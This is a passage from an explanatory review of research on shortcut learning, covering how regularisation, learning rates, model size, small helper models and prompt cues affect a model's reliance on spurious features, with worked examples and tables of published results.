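The condition on the amount of data is strict. It requires at least four examples per input in the best case, and at least 40 if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 0.1, as in the two-variable example above. MNIST with three colour channels has about 30. The proof relies on this condition, but the same pattern appeared in the normally distributed data, even though most of those experiments had only 2.5 examples per input.

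Bombari and Mondelli also link reliance to the simplicity of the spurious feature. They call a feature simple when most of its variation lies in a few directions, as when all the pixels of a background turn blue together. To test this link, they trained regression models to distinguish boats from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, treating the central square as the core feature and the border as the spurious one. They made the border less simple by adding random noise, which spread its variation over more directions. As the border became less simple, C fell and the ordinary test error rose. This fits the idea that models rely more on available features, but noise also makes the border weaker evidence of the label, so the experiment doesn't show which change reduced C.

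### Does overparameterisation act as a penalty?

Unpenalised linear regression does not rely on the spurious feature in this setting, but a two-layer ReLU network did. When Bombari and Mondelli trained one on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, C remained substantial even with λ close to zero. To explain the difference, they analysed random-feature models, which pass the input through a fixed random layer and train only the weights on its outputs.

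Their second theorem covers models with far more random features than training examples. The predictions of such a model are close to those of linear regression with the penalty

effective λ = (2d/μ₁²) × (μ̃²/n + λ/p)

Here p is the number of random features, μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function, and μ̃ measures the rest. The first term is positive even when the model has no explicit penalty, so the model behaves like a penalised linear model and C can be above zero.

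This extra penalty comes from the model's ability to memorise. The nonlinear part of the activation makes each training example slightly more similar to itself than a linear model would. This lets the model fit each example's peculiarities, including its label noise, while the weights that affect new examples stay small. Noise inputs play the same role in Sagawa and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers.

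The researchers tested the prediction by changing the activation function, using 800 inputs and 2,000 examples. The S-shaped tanh function gives an effective λ of about 0.05 without a penalty, and C was clearly positive. A nearly linear function gives an effective λ of about 0.005, and C was close to zero.

The theorem compares a large nonlinear model with a plain linear one, so it does not predict that reliance keeps growing with model size. Once p is much larger than n, adding random features reduces the second term but does not change the first. More training examples reduce the first term. The proof also requires an activation function that is symmetric about the origin, such as tanh. ReLU does not meet this condition, so the theorem applies to the ReLU network only by analogy.

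### Why does a penalty help when the groups are reweighted?

The two sets of results agree for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers had similar or higher worst-group error under a strong penalty, and Bombari and Mondelli found that a penalty creates reliance on the spurious feature. The results appear to conflict only for reweighted models.

In the two-variable formula, C grows with the strength of the correlation and is zero when α is zero. Reweighting makes the spurious feature match the label exactly half the time in the weighted data, which removes the correlation. C is then zero at every τ, and splitting the weight between the two features no longer helps.

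But this works only if the group weights affect the solution, and they stop doing so in a large model that fits every training example. A calculation with squared error shows how a penalty restores their effect. Suppose that memorising an amount r of an example's label adds r²/σ² to the sum of squared weights, where σ² is the squared length of its noise pattern. If the example has weight w in the loss, and the model memorises whatever amount minimises the total, the example influences the shared features as though its weight were

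effective weight = 1 / (σ² + λ/w)

When λ is tiny, every example has an effective weight of about 1/σ², whatever its w. When λ is large, the effective weight is proportional to w. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has about 60 times the weight of a landbird in a forest:

| Penalty λ, relative to σ² | How much more the rare example counts |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 times |
| 1 | 2 times |
| 10 | 9 times |
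| 100 | 38 times |

This simplified model comes from neither paper, but it agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that reweighting worked best when the penalty was strong enough to leave some training errors. In ordinary training, every w is 1, so a larger λ pushes the model's weights to be smaller without changing the balance between groups.

The explanation is incomplete because the two studies differ in other ways. Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers with the log loss, and their simulation used a noisy core feature. Bombari and Mondelli used squared error and a core feature that the model could extract perfectly. They also measured how much the spurious feature changes the model's output, and this effect can increase without any change in worst-group error.

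### Do large learning rates reduce reliance?

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also affect which solution a network reaches. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied its effect in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They mostly trained networks in the ordinary way, without a weight penalty, until every training example was classified correctly. The core feature always determined the label. They tested the networks on data in which the spurious feature carried no information about the label.

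Higher learning rates gave higher accuracy on these tests, up to the point where training became unstable. The networks also became more compressible, meaning they kept more of their accuracy after the researchers removed some of their units. For a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits with 97.5% agreement, accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% across learning rates. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained Swin transformer ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

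Barsbey and colleagues argue that the learning rate matters more as models become more expressive. Their results support this only in part:

| Network | Coloured digits | Two digits side by side | Object beside a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23 points | 10 points | 21 points |
| ResNet-50 | 31 points | 54 points | 11 points |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 24 points | 53 points | 9 points |

Each entry is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across learning rates. On the third dataset, where the object is the core feature, the gap shrank as the networks grew. The researchers didn't use the same range of learning rates for every network, so the gaps are not strictly comparable. The accuracy of a fully connected network with two hidden layers varied by only about 3 points on each of the first two datasets. Still, someone who compares model sizes at a single learning rate could easily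 mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of model size.

#### How could larger steps weaken a shortcut?

In Barsbey and colleagues' explanation, the network learns the spurious feature before the core one. Large steps early in training make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong answers on conflicting examples, and these mistakes come to dominate the log loss.

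Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label on 97.5% of examples, and the network follows the feature with the same margin on every example. At a margin of 1, the conflicting examples account for about 10% of the total loss. At a margin of 3 they account for 62%, and at a margin of 5 for 95%. At a margin of 5, the network is more confident in the spurious feature than 97.5% agreement justifies, so the next steps reduce the feature's weight. Large steps would therefore act as a form of reweighting that needs no group labels.

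The researchers tracked the share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training, and its peak correlated strongly with test accuracy. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the learning rate could affect both separately. They also trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, starting with a high learning rate and lowering it later. Keeping the high rate for the first 1,000 steps gave nearly all of the benefit, which gives the explanation some further support.

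Puli and colleagues had suggested a different reason, that high learning rates keep a network away from the max-margin solution and so make its margins more equal. If so, raising them should bring the average losses on agreeing and conflicting examples closer together. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on two datasets, although the difference was slight on coloured digits.

Compressibility may not be what makes these networks more robust, because averaging the weights of several trained networks can produce a network with one property but not the other.

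#### A penalty can help deep networks too

In the same experiments, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on coloured digits ranged from 71.7% to 89.7% depending on the strength of the weight penalty, almost as wide a range as across learning rates. The best accuracy with both a penalty and a high learning rate was 94.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best learning rate alone.

Bombari and Mondelli's theory doesn't predict this benefit. In their linear setting with enough data, an unpenalised model doesn't rely on the shortcut, so a penalty can only add reliance. A deep network relies heavily on the shortcut even without a penalty, and it learns its own features, unlike linear regression or a random-feature model. The penalty may work partly through the learning rate. ResNets contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. Shrinking those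 weights therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged but makes each later training step larger relative to the weights.

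## What do low-capacity models learn from the same data?

A low-capacity model can only learn simple rules, so if it does well on a hard task, the data may contain a shortcut. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* applies this idea in two ways. Developers can treat a small model's high score as a sign of a shortcut, and they can use the small model's predictions to steer a larger model away from it. Both uses require a small model that can learn the shortcut but not the core feature.

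### How does a small model compare with a large one?

Dagaev and colleagues trained two models on MNIST digits whose colour correlated with their class. The small one was softmax regression, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values. The large one was ResNet-56, a deep image-recognition network. They also trained both models on plain digits, for comparison. The accuracies are averages over ten runs:

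| Training digits | Test digits | Softmax regression | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | Coloured | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Coloured | Plain | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| Plain | Plain | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Plain | Coloured | 89.9% | 96.9% |

The large network lost 61.5 points when the colour was removed, and the small model lost 35.3. The large network therefore relied more on colour, although it could learn the shapes almost perfectly. The unfamiliar look of the plain digits probably explains little of the drop, since the network trained on plain digits lost less than three points on coloured ones. More likely, the large network could classify so well by colour that almost no training signal was left for learning shape.

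The researchers then used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They gave each class its own artistic style, so that texture became a shortcut. The small model had four simple filters and a classification layer, and the large one was a ten-layer ResNet.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised | Stylised | 70.1% | 88.0% |
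| Stylised | Plain | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Plain | Plain | 8.5% | 41.4% |
| Plain | Stylised | 1.3% | 2.2% |

Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 8.5% and 41.4% as the results of stylised training on plain pictures, but its appendix shows that they come from plain training.)

The fall to chance is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because networks trained on plain pictures did almost as badly on stylised ones. The small model's accuracy within each kind of picture is more informative, because it could hardly recognise the objects in plain photographs but classified 70.1% of the stylised ones correctly. It must therefore have been using the styles.

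### Is a small gap a reliable warning?

The small model trailed the large one by 8.8 points on plain digits but by only 2.9 points on coloured digits, where Dagaev and colleagues had added a shortcut. They treat such a small gap as a warning. But softmax regression also scored above 90% on plain digits, without the added shortcut. A high score from a small model means that a simple rule fits the data, and sometimes that rule is the right one. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) describes a wine dataset on which a low-capacity model matched a high-capacity one at perfect accuracy, and interprets this as a sign that the patterns in the data are not very complex.

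The size of the gap also depends on the measure used. Softmax regression made about 23 times as many errors as ResNet-56 on plain digits and about 30 times as many on coloured digits. By this ratio, the small model was no closer to the large one when the shortcut was present.

The warning therefore depends on how well the developer judges how hard the task should be. For example, Dagaev and colleagues would distrust a one-layer network that classified medical images well. A large gap doesn't prove that the data are safe, either. A shortcut that appears in only a few examples barely raises the small model's average score, and some shortcuts may be too complex for a small model to learn.

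#### A fake-news corpus

In one recent case, several other checks supported the warning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. The real articles all came from one news agency, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A linear classifier using only words and word pairs scored an F1 of 0.9905. (F1 combines the share of the model's "fake" predictions that are correct with the share of fake articles it identifies.) DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, scored 0.9993.

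Judging whether a news story is true usually requires outside evidence, so such a high score from a word-counting model is suspicious. Verma looked for the reason in several ways:

- The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. But removing it, along with duplicate articles, lowered the F1 score of a second linear classifier only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.
- Training that classifier on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, was enough for a score of 0.933.
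- Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left a score of 0.926. These included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "image", which are typical of web pages.

The shortcut was therefore the publishers' general style, not a few words that a developer could delete.

Verma then trained the models on articles with some topic labels and tested them on articles with others. The linear classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 5.2 points. DistilBERT's fell by 12.9 points, and it did worse than the linear classifier in all five training runs. As with the coloured digits, the larger model did better on familiar data but worse after the change. On LIAR, a collection of short political claims, both kinds of model ranked true and false claims little better than chance.

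This is good evidence that the scores do not measure truthfulness, but weaker evidence about capacity. Verma compared only one transformer with the linear models and did not tune its training settings. The topic labels also reflect which section or outlet an article came from, so the test changed several things at once. The LIAR claims average 18 words and the news articles 415, so length may explain part of that failure.

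#### Reading the weights of a linear model

*Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) uses a linear model to identify individual shortcut features. It trains logistic regression on all the features and removes any whose weight is more than twice the average size. In census data used to predict income, capital gains had a weight of 23.6, above the threshold of 8.7.

A large weight shows that a feature is useful to the linear model, but core features can be as useful as spurious ones. Capital gains are a form of income, so they may be legitimate evidence of a high income. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units.

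Before the removal, adding large capital gains to low-income profiles changed every prediction. Afterwards it necessarily changed none, because the model no longer received that feature. Changing each person's marital status to "husband" was a more informative test. It altered 21.2% of predictions before the removal and 7.7% afterwards, so the retrained network relied less on another questionable feature.

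### How can a small model guide a large one?

Dagaev and colleagues' second method has two stages. They first train the small model in the ordinary way. They then train the large network on the same examples, giving each one the weight

weight = 1 − small model's probability for the correct label

Examples that are easy for the small model get little weight. The weights in each mini-batch (the group of examples used for one training step) are divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

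Take an invented mini-batch of five pictures of planes and ships, two of which contain a coloured line that gives away the label. (The actual mini-batches had 256 pictures.)

| Picture | Small model's probability for the correct label | Weight | Weight ÷ total | Large network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane with line | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.2 |
| Ship with line | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.2 |
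| Plain plane | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.233 | 0.5 |
| Plain ship | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.300 | 0.8 |
| Unusual plain ship | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.433 | 1.0 |

The weights add up to 1.50. Multiplying each loss by its weight's share of that total and adding the results gives a mini-batch loss of about 0.80, compared with an unweighted average of 0.54. The two pictures with a line make up 40% of the examples but have only about 3% of the weight. Learning to use the line would hardly reduce this loss, so the network has to learn to recognise planes and ships.

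The method doesn't require a record of which pictures contain the shortcut, but it does require enough pictures whose labels the shortcut doesn't predict. If every picture had a line that matched its label, the small model would fit them all easily. Dividing by the total would scale the tiny weights back up, and the network could still learn the line.

#### The CIFAR-10 experiments

To test the method, the researchers made a two-class task from each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Each task had 9,000 training pictures. They added a cue, either local or global, to a random 30% of the pictures in each class. The local cue was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The global cue was a faint pattern of noise across the whole picture, different for each class.

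The small model had one layer of four filters with no nonlinearity, followed by a classification layer, so it was effectively a linear classifier. The large networks were ResNet-56 and VGG-11. The researchers tested them on pictures where the cue matched the class, pictures where it pointed to the other class, and plain pictures.

After ordinary training, the large networks did very well when the cue matched and poorly when it conflicted. With weights from the small model, they did about equally well on all three test sets.

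To check whether low capacity mattered, the researchers also computed weights from a large network of the same design as the one they were training. They then tested how well a simple classifier could tell from a picture's weight whether the picture contained a cue:

| Source of the weights | Local cue | Global cue |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Large network | 70.0% | 70.0% |

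Since 70% of the pictures had no cue, always answering "no cue" would also be right 70% of the time. The large network's weights therefore gave this classifier essentially no useful information, probably because the network could fit nearly all the pictures, with or without a cue.

Weights from the large network still improved accuracy on conflicting pictures compared with ordinary training, but much less than weights from the small model did. One possible reason is that each weight is divided by the total, so a weight of 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as a weight of 0.0001, even though both are close to zero. The large network's weights also lowered accuracy on plain pictures and on pictures where the cue matched.

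#### Why does the benefit shrink on easy pairs?

The researchers measured the overall benefit of weighting by adding the change in performance on conflicting pictures to the change on plain ones. They expressed each accuracy p as its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. For example, if accuracy on conflicting pictures rises from 60% to 90%, the gain is 1.79. If accuracy on plain pictures also falls from 95% to 93%, the loss is 0.36, so the overall benefit is 1.43.

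The benefit was smaller for pairs that the large network could easily tell apart in pictures without a cue, such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the small model could learn something about the objects in these pairs. It would then give low weights to pictures without a cue as well as to those with one, so the large network would lose useful examples.

The large network may also rely less on the cue from the start because the cue helps it less on easy pairs. Mulchandani and Kim found that a cue has little effect when it appears on pictures that are easy to classify without it.

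The small model may not be learning a core feature of the objects, either. A linear classifier could separate many frogs from ships by the colour of the water. The plain test pictures have the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so losing this second shortcut would show up as worse performance in the experiment.

### How weak should the small model be?

Language experiments show that problems can arise when the small model is too capable. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used TinyBERT, which has about 4 million weights, to guide a 110-million-weight version of BERT. They trained both on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where the shared-words shortcut fails on half the pairs.

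In 43% of 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and the two sentences shared many words. These two known shortcuts accounted for most of these errors, although nobody had specified them when training the model.

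Sanh and colleagues combined the two models in a product of experts, which multiplies their probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. They kept TinyBERT fixed and trained BERT to make the combined prediction correct, then used BERT alone at test time.

A product of experts pushes the large model harder than weighting does, because the large model has to overcome the small model's mistake as well as get the answer right itself. Suppose there are two labels, and TinyBERT gives the correct one a probability of 5% while BERT gives it 95%. The combined probability is 50%, so the example still exerts a pull of 0.5 on BERT's weights. Under Dagaev and colleagues' weighting method, the pull would be 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, before dividing by the total.

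| Model | MNLI | HANS, shortcut agrees | HANS, shortcut conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary training | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The product of experts more than doubled BERT's accuracy on conflicting pairs but lowered it by 17 points on agreeing ones. Across both halves of HANS, accuracy rose only from about 62% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding back some of the ordinary loss recovered most of the accuracy on agreeing pairs but lost about half of the gain on conflicting ones.

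The researchers then tried larger helper models. With a helper of 41.4 million weights, BERT reached 97% on HANS pairs that conflict with the shortcut, but only 3% on pairs that agree with it and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance for three labels. BERT had learned to give the opposite of the shortcut's answer. A larger helper gets more examples right without relying on the shortcut, so BERT learns less from those examples and more from the few that the helper gets wrong.

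Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, also found that the large model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, when they trained the small model separately and kept it fixed. They had deliberately chosen small models that did well on their own, and they think these models had learned far more than the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues therefore trained the two models together. Their loss function combines the loss of the joint prediction with 0.2 times the small model's own loss, which encourages the small model to learn the simple patterns. A constraint also discourages the two models from using the same information. When they used two models of equal capacity, the results were often worse than with ordinary training, because the model meant to learn only simple patterns learned complex ones too.

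| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Trained with a small model | Reference method that knows the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | background colour | 67.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| Questions about pictures | usual answer to that type of question | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| HANS | shared words | 61.0% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Animal photographs | background | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

These accuracies are for test sets in which the shortcut is unhelpful or misleading. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The improvement was smallest for the animal photographs, where the small model reached about 81% on its own and had probably learned a good deal about the animals. The researchers used a setting of 0.2 for every task, but they chose it using examples in which the shortcut fails, and a developer may not have such examples.

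### Does the helper have to be small?

A full-size network can also serve as the helper model if its training keeps it from learning the core feature. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained two networks of the same size at the same time. The first network's loss multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the network's probability for the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q at 0.7, an example with a p of 0.9 keeps about 93% of its gradient, but one with a p of 0.1 keeps only 20%. Training therefore emphasizes the examples the network already gets right, which early on are mostly the agreeing examples.

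The second network learns with the ordinary loss, weighted by

weight = first network's loss ÷ (first network's loss + second network's loss)

A conflicting example with losses of 4 and 1 gets a weight of 0.8, while an agreeing example with losses of 0.01 and 0.09 gets a weight of 0.1.

Nam and colleagues tested this on digits whose colours matched their class in 95% to 99.5% of training examples. In the test set, colour was unrelated to the digit.

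| Agreement in training | Ordinary training | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% |

The benefit grew with agreement, from about 8 to 28 points. When the researchers trained the first network with the ordinary loss instead, the second network's accuracy at 99% agreement was 49.9%, no better than when it was trained alone. A network of this size trained with the ordinary loss learns colour but also partly learns shape, so its mistakes don't identify the conflicting examples clearly enough.

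The method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues checked this by swapping the features' roles, so that the task was to name the colour and the digit was the spurious feature. Ordinary training at 99% agreement then gave 99.97% accuracy, so the digit, which is harder to learn, did not become a shortcut as colour had.

### Why are small models sometimes the less reliant ones?

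TinyBERT followed the shortcut almost every time, but in Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted experiments, small models relied on the shortcut less than large ones did. The results differ because TinyBERT, unlike those small models, could not learn the core feature.

In those experiments, the small Waterbirds classifier used features from a pretrained network, which already contained information about the birds. Hair colour in CelebA is simple enough for a narrow network to learn. TinyBERT's task was harder because HANS requires a model to work out how the grammar of one sentence relates to that of another.

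Under reweighting, a rule that follows the shortcut has an error of about 50%. If a small model can classify 75% of examples correctly by the core feature, switching to that feature halves the error to 25%. If it can classify only 52% correctly, the error falls only to 48%. The reweighted model may then stop following the shortcut, but it has no substantially more accurate rule to replace it.

Training the same model on data without the shortcut is a simple test of whether it can learn the intended features. Softmax regression scored 90.8% on plain digits, so reweighting could probably make it rely on shape. The small model for Tiny ImageNet scored 8.5% on plain photographs, so reweighting could do little to improve it. Dagaev and colleagues did not test these predictions.

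Reach also helps to explain why experiments with ordinary training disagree about which model relies more on a shortcut:

| Experiment | Models that can learn the core feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | both | the large model relied more on colour |
| MNLI and HANS | mainly the large one | the small model relied more on shared words |
| Fake news | neither | both relied on style, and the large model lost more when the topics changed |

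In the fake-news corpus, neither model had the outside evidence needed to check a story, so extra capacity could only help the larger model recognise the publisher's style more precisely. In MNLI, extra capacity and pretraining gave BERT an alternative to the shortcut. Each row compares only one or two pairs of models, so this explanation is plausible but not established as a general rule.

A good helper and a good final classifier therefore need opposite properties. TinyBERT cannot learn the grammar, so its errors are useful for training BERT, but it is a poor choice for the task itself. A small model that can learn the core feature may be a good classifier once the groups are reweighted, but using its predictions to train a larger model would neglect the examples the larger model should learn from.

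## Do larger language models follow misleading cues more?

Larger language models do not consistently follow misleading cues more than smaller ones. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, larger models did worse on some tasks, but several of those trends reversed in still larger models. In newer experiments, a model's training often matters more than its size.

### How can a prompt create a shortcut?

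The shortcuts described so far came from training. A language model can also pick one up from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Users often give a model a few solved examples followed by a new case, and the model answers by continuing the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, two positive and two negative, and only the positive ones end with the sentence "This is a shortcut." A model could label all four correctly either by judging the reviewer's opinion or by checking for the sentence. If the next review is negative but ends with the same sentence, the two methods give different labels. The sentence is a spurious feature with 100% agreement in the prompt, and the new review is a conflicting example.

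A model's size could affect whether it notices the link between cue and label, whether it follows the cue, and whether it can solve the task without the cue. Errors on conflicting examples reflect all three. Suppose the cue decides a share f of the model's answers, and the model answers the rest as accurately as it does without the cue. If that accuracy is a, and there are two labels, then

accuracy on conflicting examples = (1 − f) × a

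A model that ignores the cue and guesses scores 50%. A model that could solve every example but follows the cue half the time also scores 50%. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure a separately, on examples without the cue. Then f is the relative loss of accuracy:

f = (a − accuracy on conflicting examples) / a

If f is zero, we still can't tell whether the model missed the cue or detected it but didn't use it.

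### What did the first experiments find?

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, with 1.3 billion to 13 billion weights. The models classified product reviews, offensive posts, and film reviews from two datasets, using prompts with four examples. The researchers added a cue to the end of the prompt examples with one label, then added the same cue to test examples with a different label. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut."

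Putting the cue only in the prompt changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and putting it only in the test examples changed accuracy by less than 4%. The much larger drops when the cue was in both places must therefore come mainly from the link between cue and label.

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. When the cue was a word, the larger GPT-2's accuracy fell by an average of 33.7 points on three datasets, while the smaller one's fell by only 1.0. But the smaller model's accuracy without the cue was 50% to 52%, about the same as guessing, so it may not have detected the word. When the cue was a sentence, the smaller model was also misled, and its accuracy on product reviews fell from 52.4% to 9.9%.

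The OPT models are a better test because all four could do the tasks. Averaging the published results over the four datasets and converting them to relative losses gives:

| OPT model | Accuracy without the cue | Relative loss, word | Relative loss, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 84.1% | 10% | 35% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 7% | 37% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 11% | 34% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 21% | 37% |

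The sentence cue misled all four sizes about equally. The word cue misled the largest model about twice as often as the smallest, but the effect did not rise steadily with size. On one of the film-review datasets, the smallest and largest models lost about the same amount. The evidence for a size effect among the OPT models comes from one model and one kind of cue.

The researchers also reported that larger models were misled more when extracting information from text, but their figures for OPT show the opposite trend. In one task, they put a marker around the director's name in the examples and around an actor's name in the test question. Averaged over two datasets and two kinds of marker, accuracy fell by 9.2 points in the smallest OPT model and 5.5 in the largest.

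#### Does the cue's position or frequency matter?

A cue did the most damage at the end of the text and the least at random positions. The main classification experiments always put it at the end, so they probably show a stronger effect than a cue with no fixed position would have. Repeating a cue word within each example increased the damage, while adding more examples to the prompt generally reduced it. Models also used a Biblical or Shakespearean writing style as a shortcut, so the cue didn't have to be an obvious insertion.

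Less intuitively, in prompts with eight examples, a cue in just one example did more damage than a cue in four. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that language models can identify a shortcut from a single example, but that doesn't explain why a cue in four had a smaller effect. In the GPT-2 film-review experiments described earlier, the model learned the cue during training and relied on it more when it appeared in more reviews.

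### Which tasks got harder for larger models?

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) described a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest received 99 entries and awarded prizes to 11. The organisers defined a larger model as one trained with more compute, which is the total amount of calculation used in training. A model could have used more compute because it had more weights or because it had seen more text, so the contest did not isolate the effect of capacity.

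Two of the causes McKenzie and colleagues proposed involve misleading cues. One is an easy distractor task that resembles the real task. For example, a model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models seem unable to handle the question format and answer almost at random. Larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but fail to process the "not", so they choose the wrong answer more often than chance.

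The other cause is a set of correctly labelled but misleading examples. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the prompt describes ten bets and labels each one a good or bad decision. Every good decision won money and every bad one lost it, so the outcome predicts the label perfectly. In the test question, the outcome predicts the wrong label. A player takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a bad decision.

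All the model families started near chance on this task, then fell below it at around 10²² training operations. A score well below 50% on a two-choice question means that the model is systematically choosing the wrong answer. If nothing else in the question favours that answer, the model must be following the cue.

A model can get the right answer without solving the problem. Another prize-winning task, Repetitive Algebra, gives ten solved equations. The answer to the first nine is 39, and the answer to the tenth is 35. The answer to the test question is also 39, so a model that copies the most common answer gets it right. A larger model that copies the latest answer instead would do worse, although neither model did any algebra.

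### Did the trends continue in larger models?

Soon after the contest, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four.

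Six of the 11 tasks involve a distractor task or misleading examples. The PaLM accuracies on these were:

| Task | What misleads the model | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | outcome of the bet | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Repetitive Algebra | latest answer in the prompt | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |
| Significant figures | rounding by decimal places | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
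| Negated questions | answer to the question without "not" | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Choosing new information | option that repeats the prompt | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Breaking a pattern | the repeated pattern | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly. It fits the Hindsight Neglect results well, since the 8-billion-parameter model gave the answer suggested by the outcome 80% of the time and the largest model about 12%.

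The 1-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter models had similar scores on this task. The smaller one was probably guessing, while the larger one may have followed the outcome on some bets and judged the odds correctly on others. Their accuracy alone can't confirm either explanation.

Some of the recoveries were weak. On negated questions, the largest model did better than the 62-billion one but worse than the smallest. But it scored 61.7% on this task when the prompt included one solved example, and 89.0% when the researchers added step-by-step reasoning to that example. On choosing new information, adding the reasoning raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 83.4%. A model can therefore fail on a misleading question even though it is large enough to solve it. However, adding reasoning lowered accuracy on significant figures from 72.8% to 32.5%.

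McKenzie and colleagues later obtained results for GPT-4 on some of the tasks. It did well on Hindsight Neglect and on the task of choosing new information, and was nearly perfect on Repetitive Algebra. They had no details of its size or training, so these results do not show how much its size contributed. All the models in these early experiments are now several generations old.

### Are newer models less easily misled?

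Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, gave models a hint that said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They kept each model's written reasoning fixed and tested whether the hint significantly changed the accuracy of its final answers. Each model did six mathematical or logical tasks.

| Model | Main training method after pretraining | Tasks on which the hint had a significant effect |
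|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | human feedback | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | human feedback | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | imitation of a stronger model's reasoning | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | imitation of a stronger model's reasoning | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | instruction examples | 3 of 6 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | reinforcement learning | 0 of 6 |

The larger Llama model resisted the hint better, but the hint affected the two Qwen models trained by imitation on the same number of tasks, despite their different sizes. The three 32-billion-parameter models share a base model, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, was unaffected on all six tasks.

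These counts do not measure how strong the effects were. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, the average relative loss was only 2.5%. The researchers kept the reasoning text fixed, so the experiment measures whether a model follows a hint once the reasoning is complete, not how the hint might have affected the reasoning itself. It also doesn't test whether the model can detect a pattern in examples, since the hint is stated openly.

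#### Irrelevant numbers in maths problems

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues added irrelevant conditions to problems from Math500, a set of 500 maths problems. For example, one problem is to find the sum of three values of a function, and the altered version also includes the conditions a = 7 and b = −5, which aren't needed to solve it. They measured the relative loss of accuracy with the same formula as for f above.

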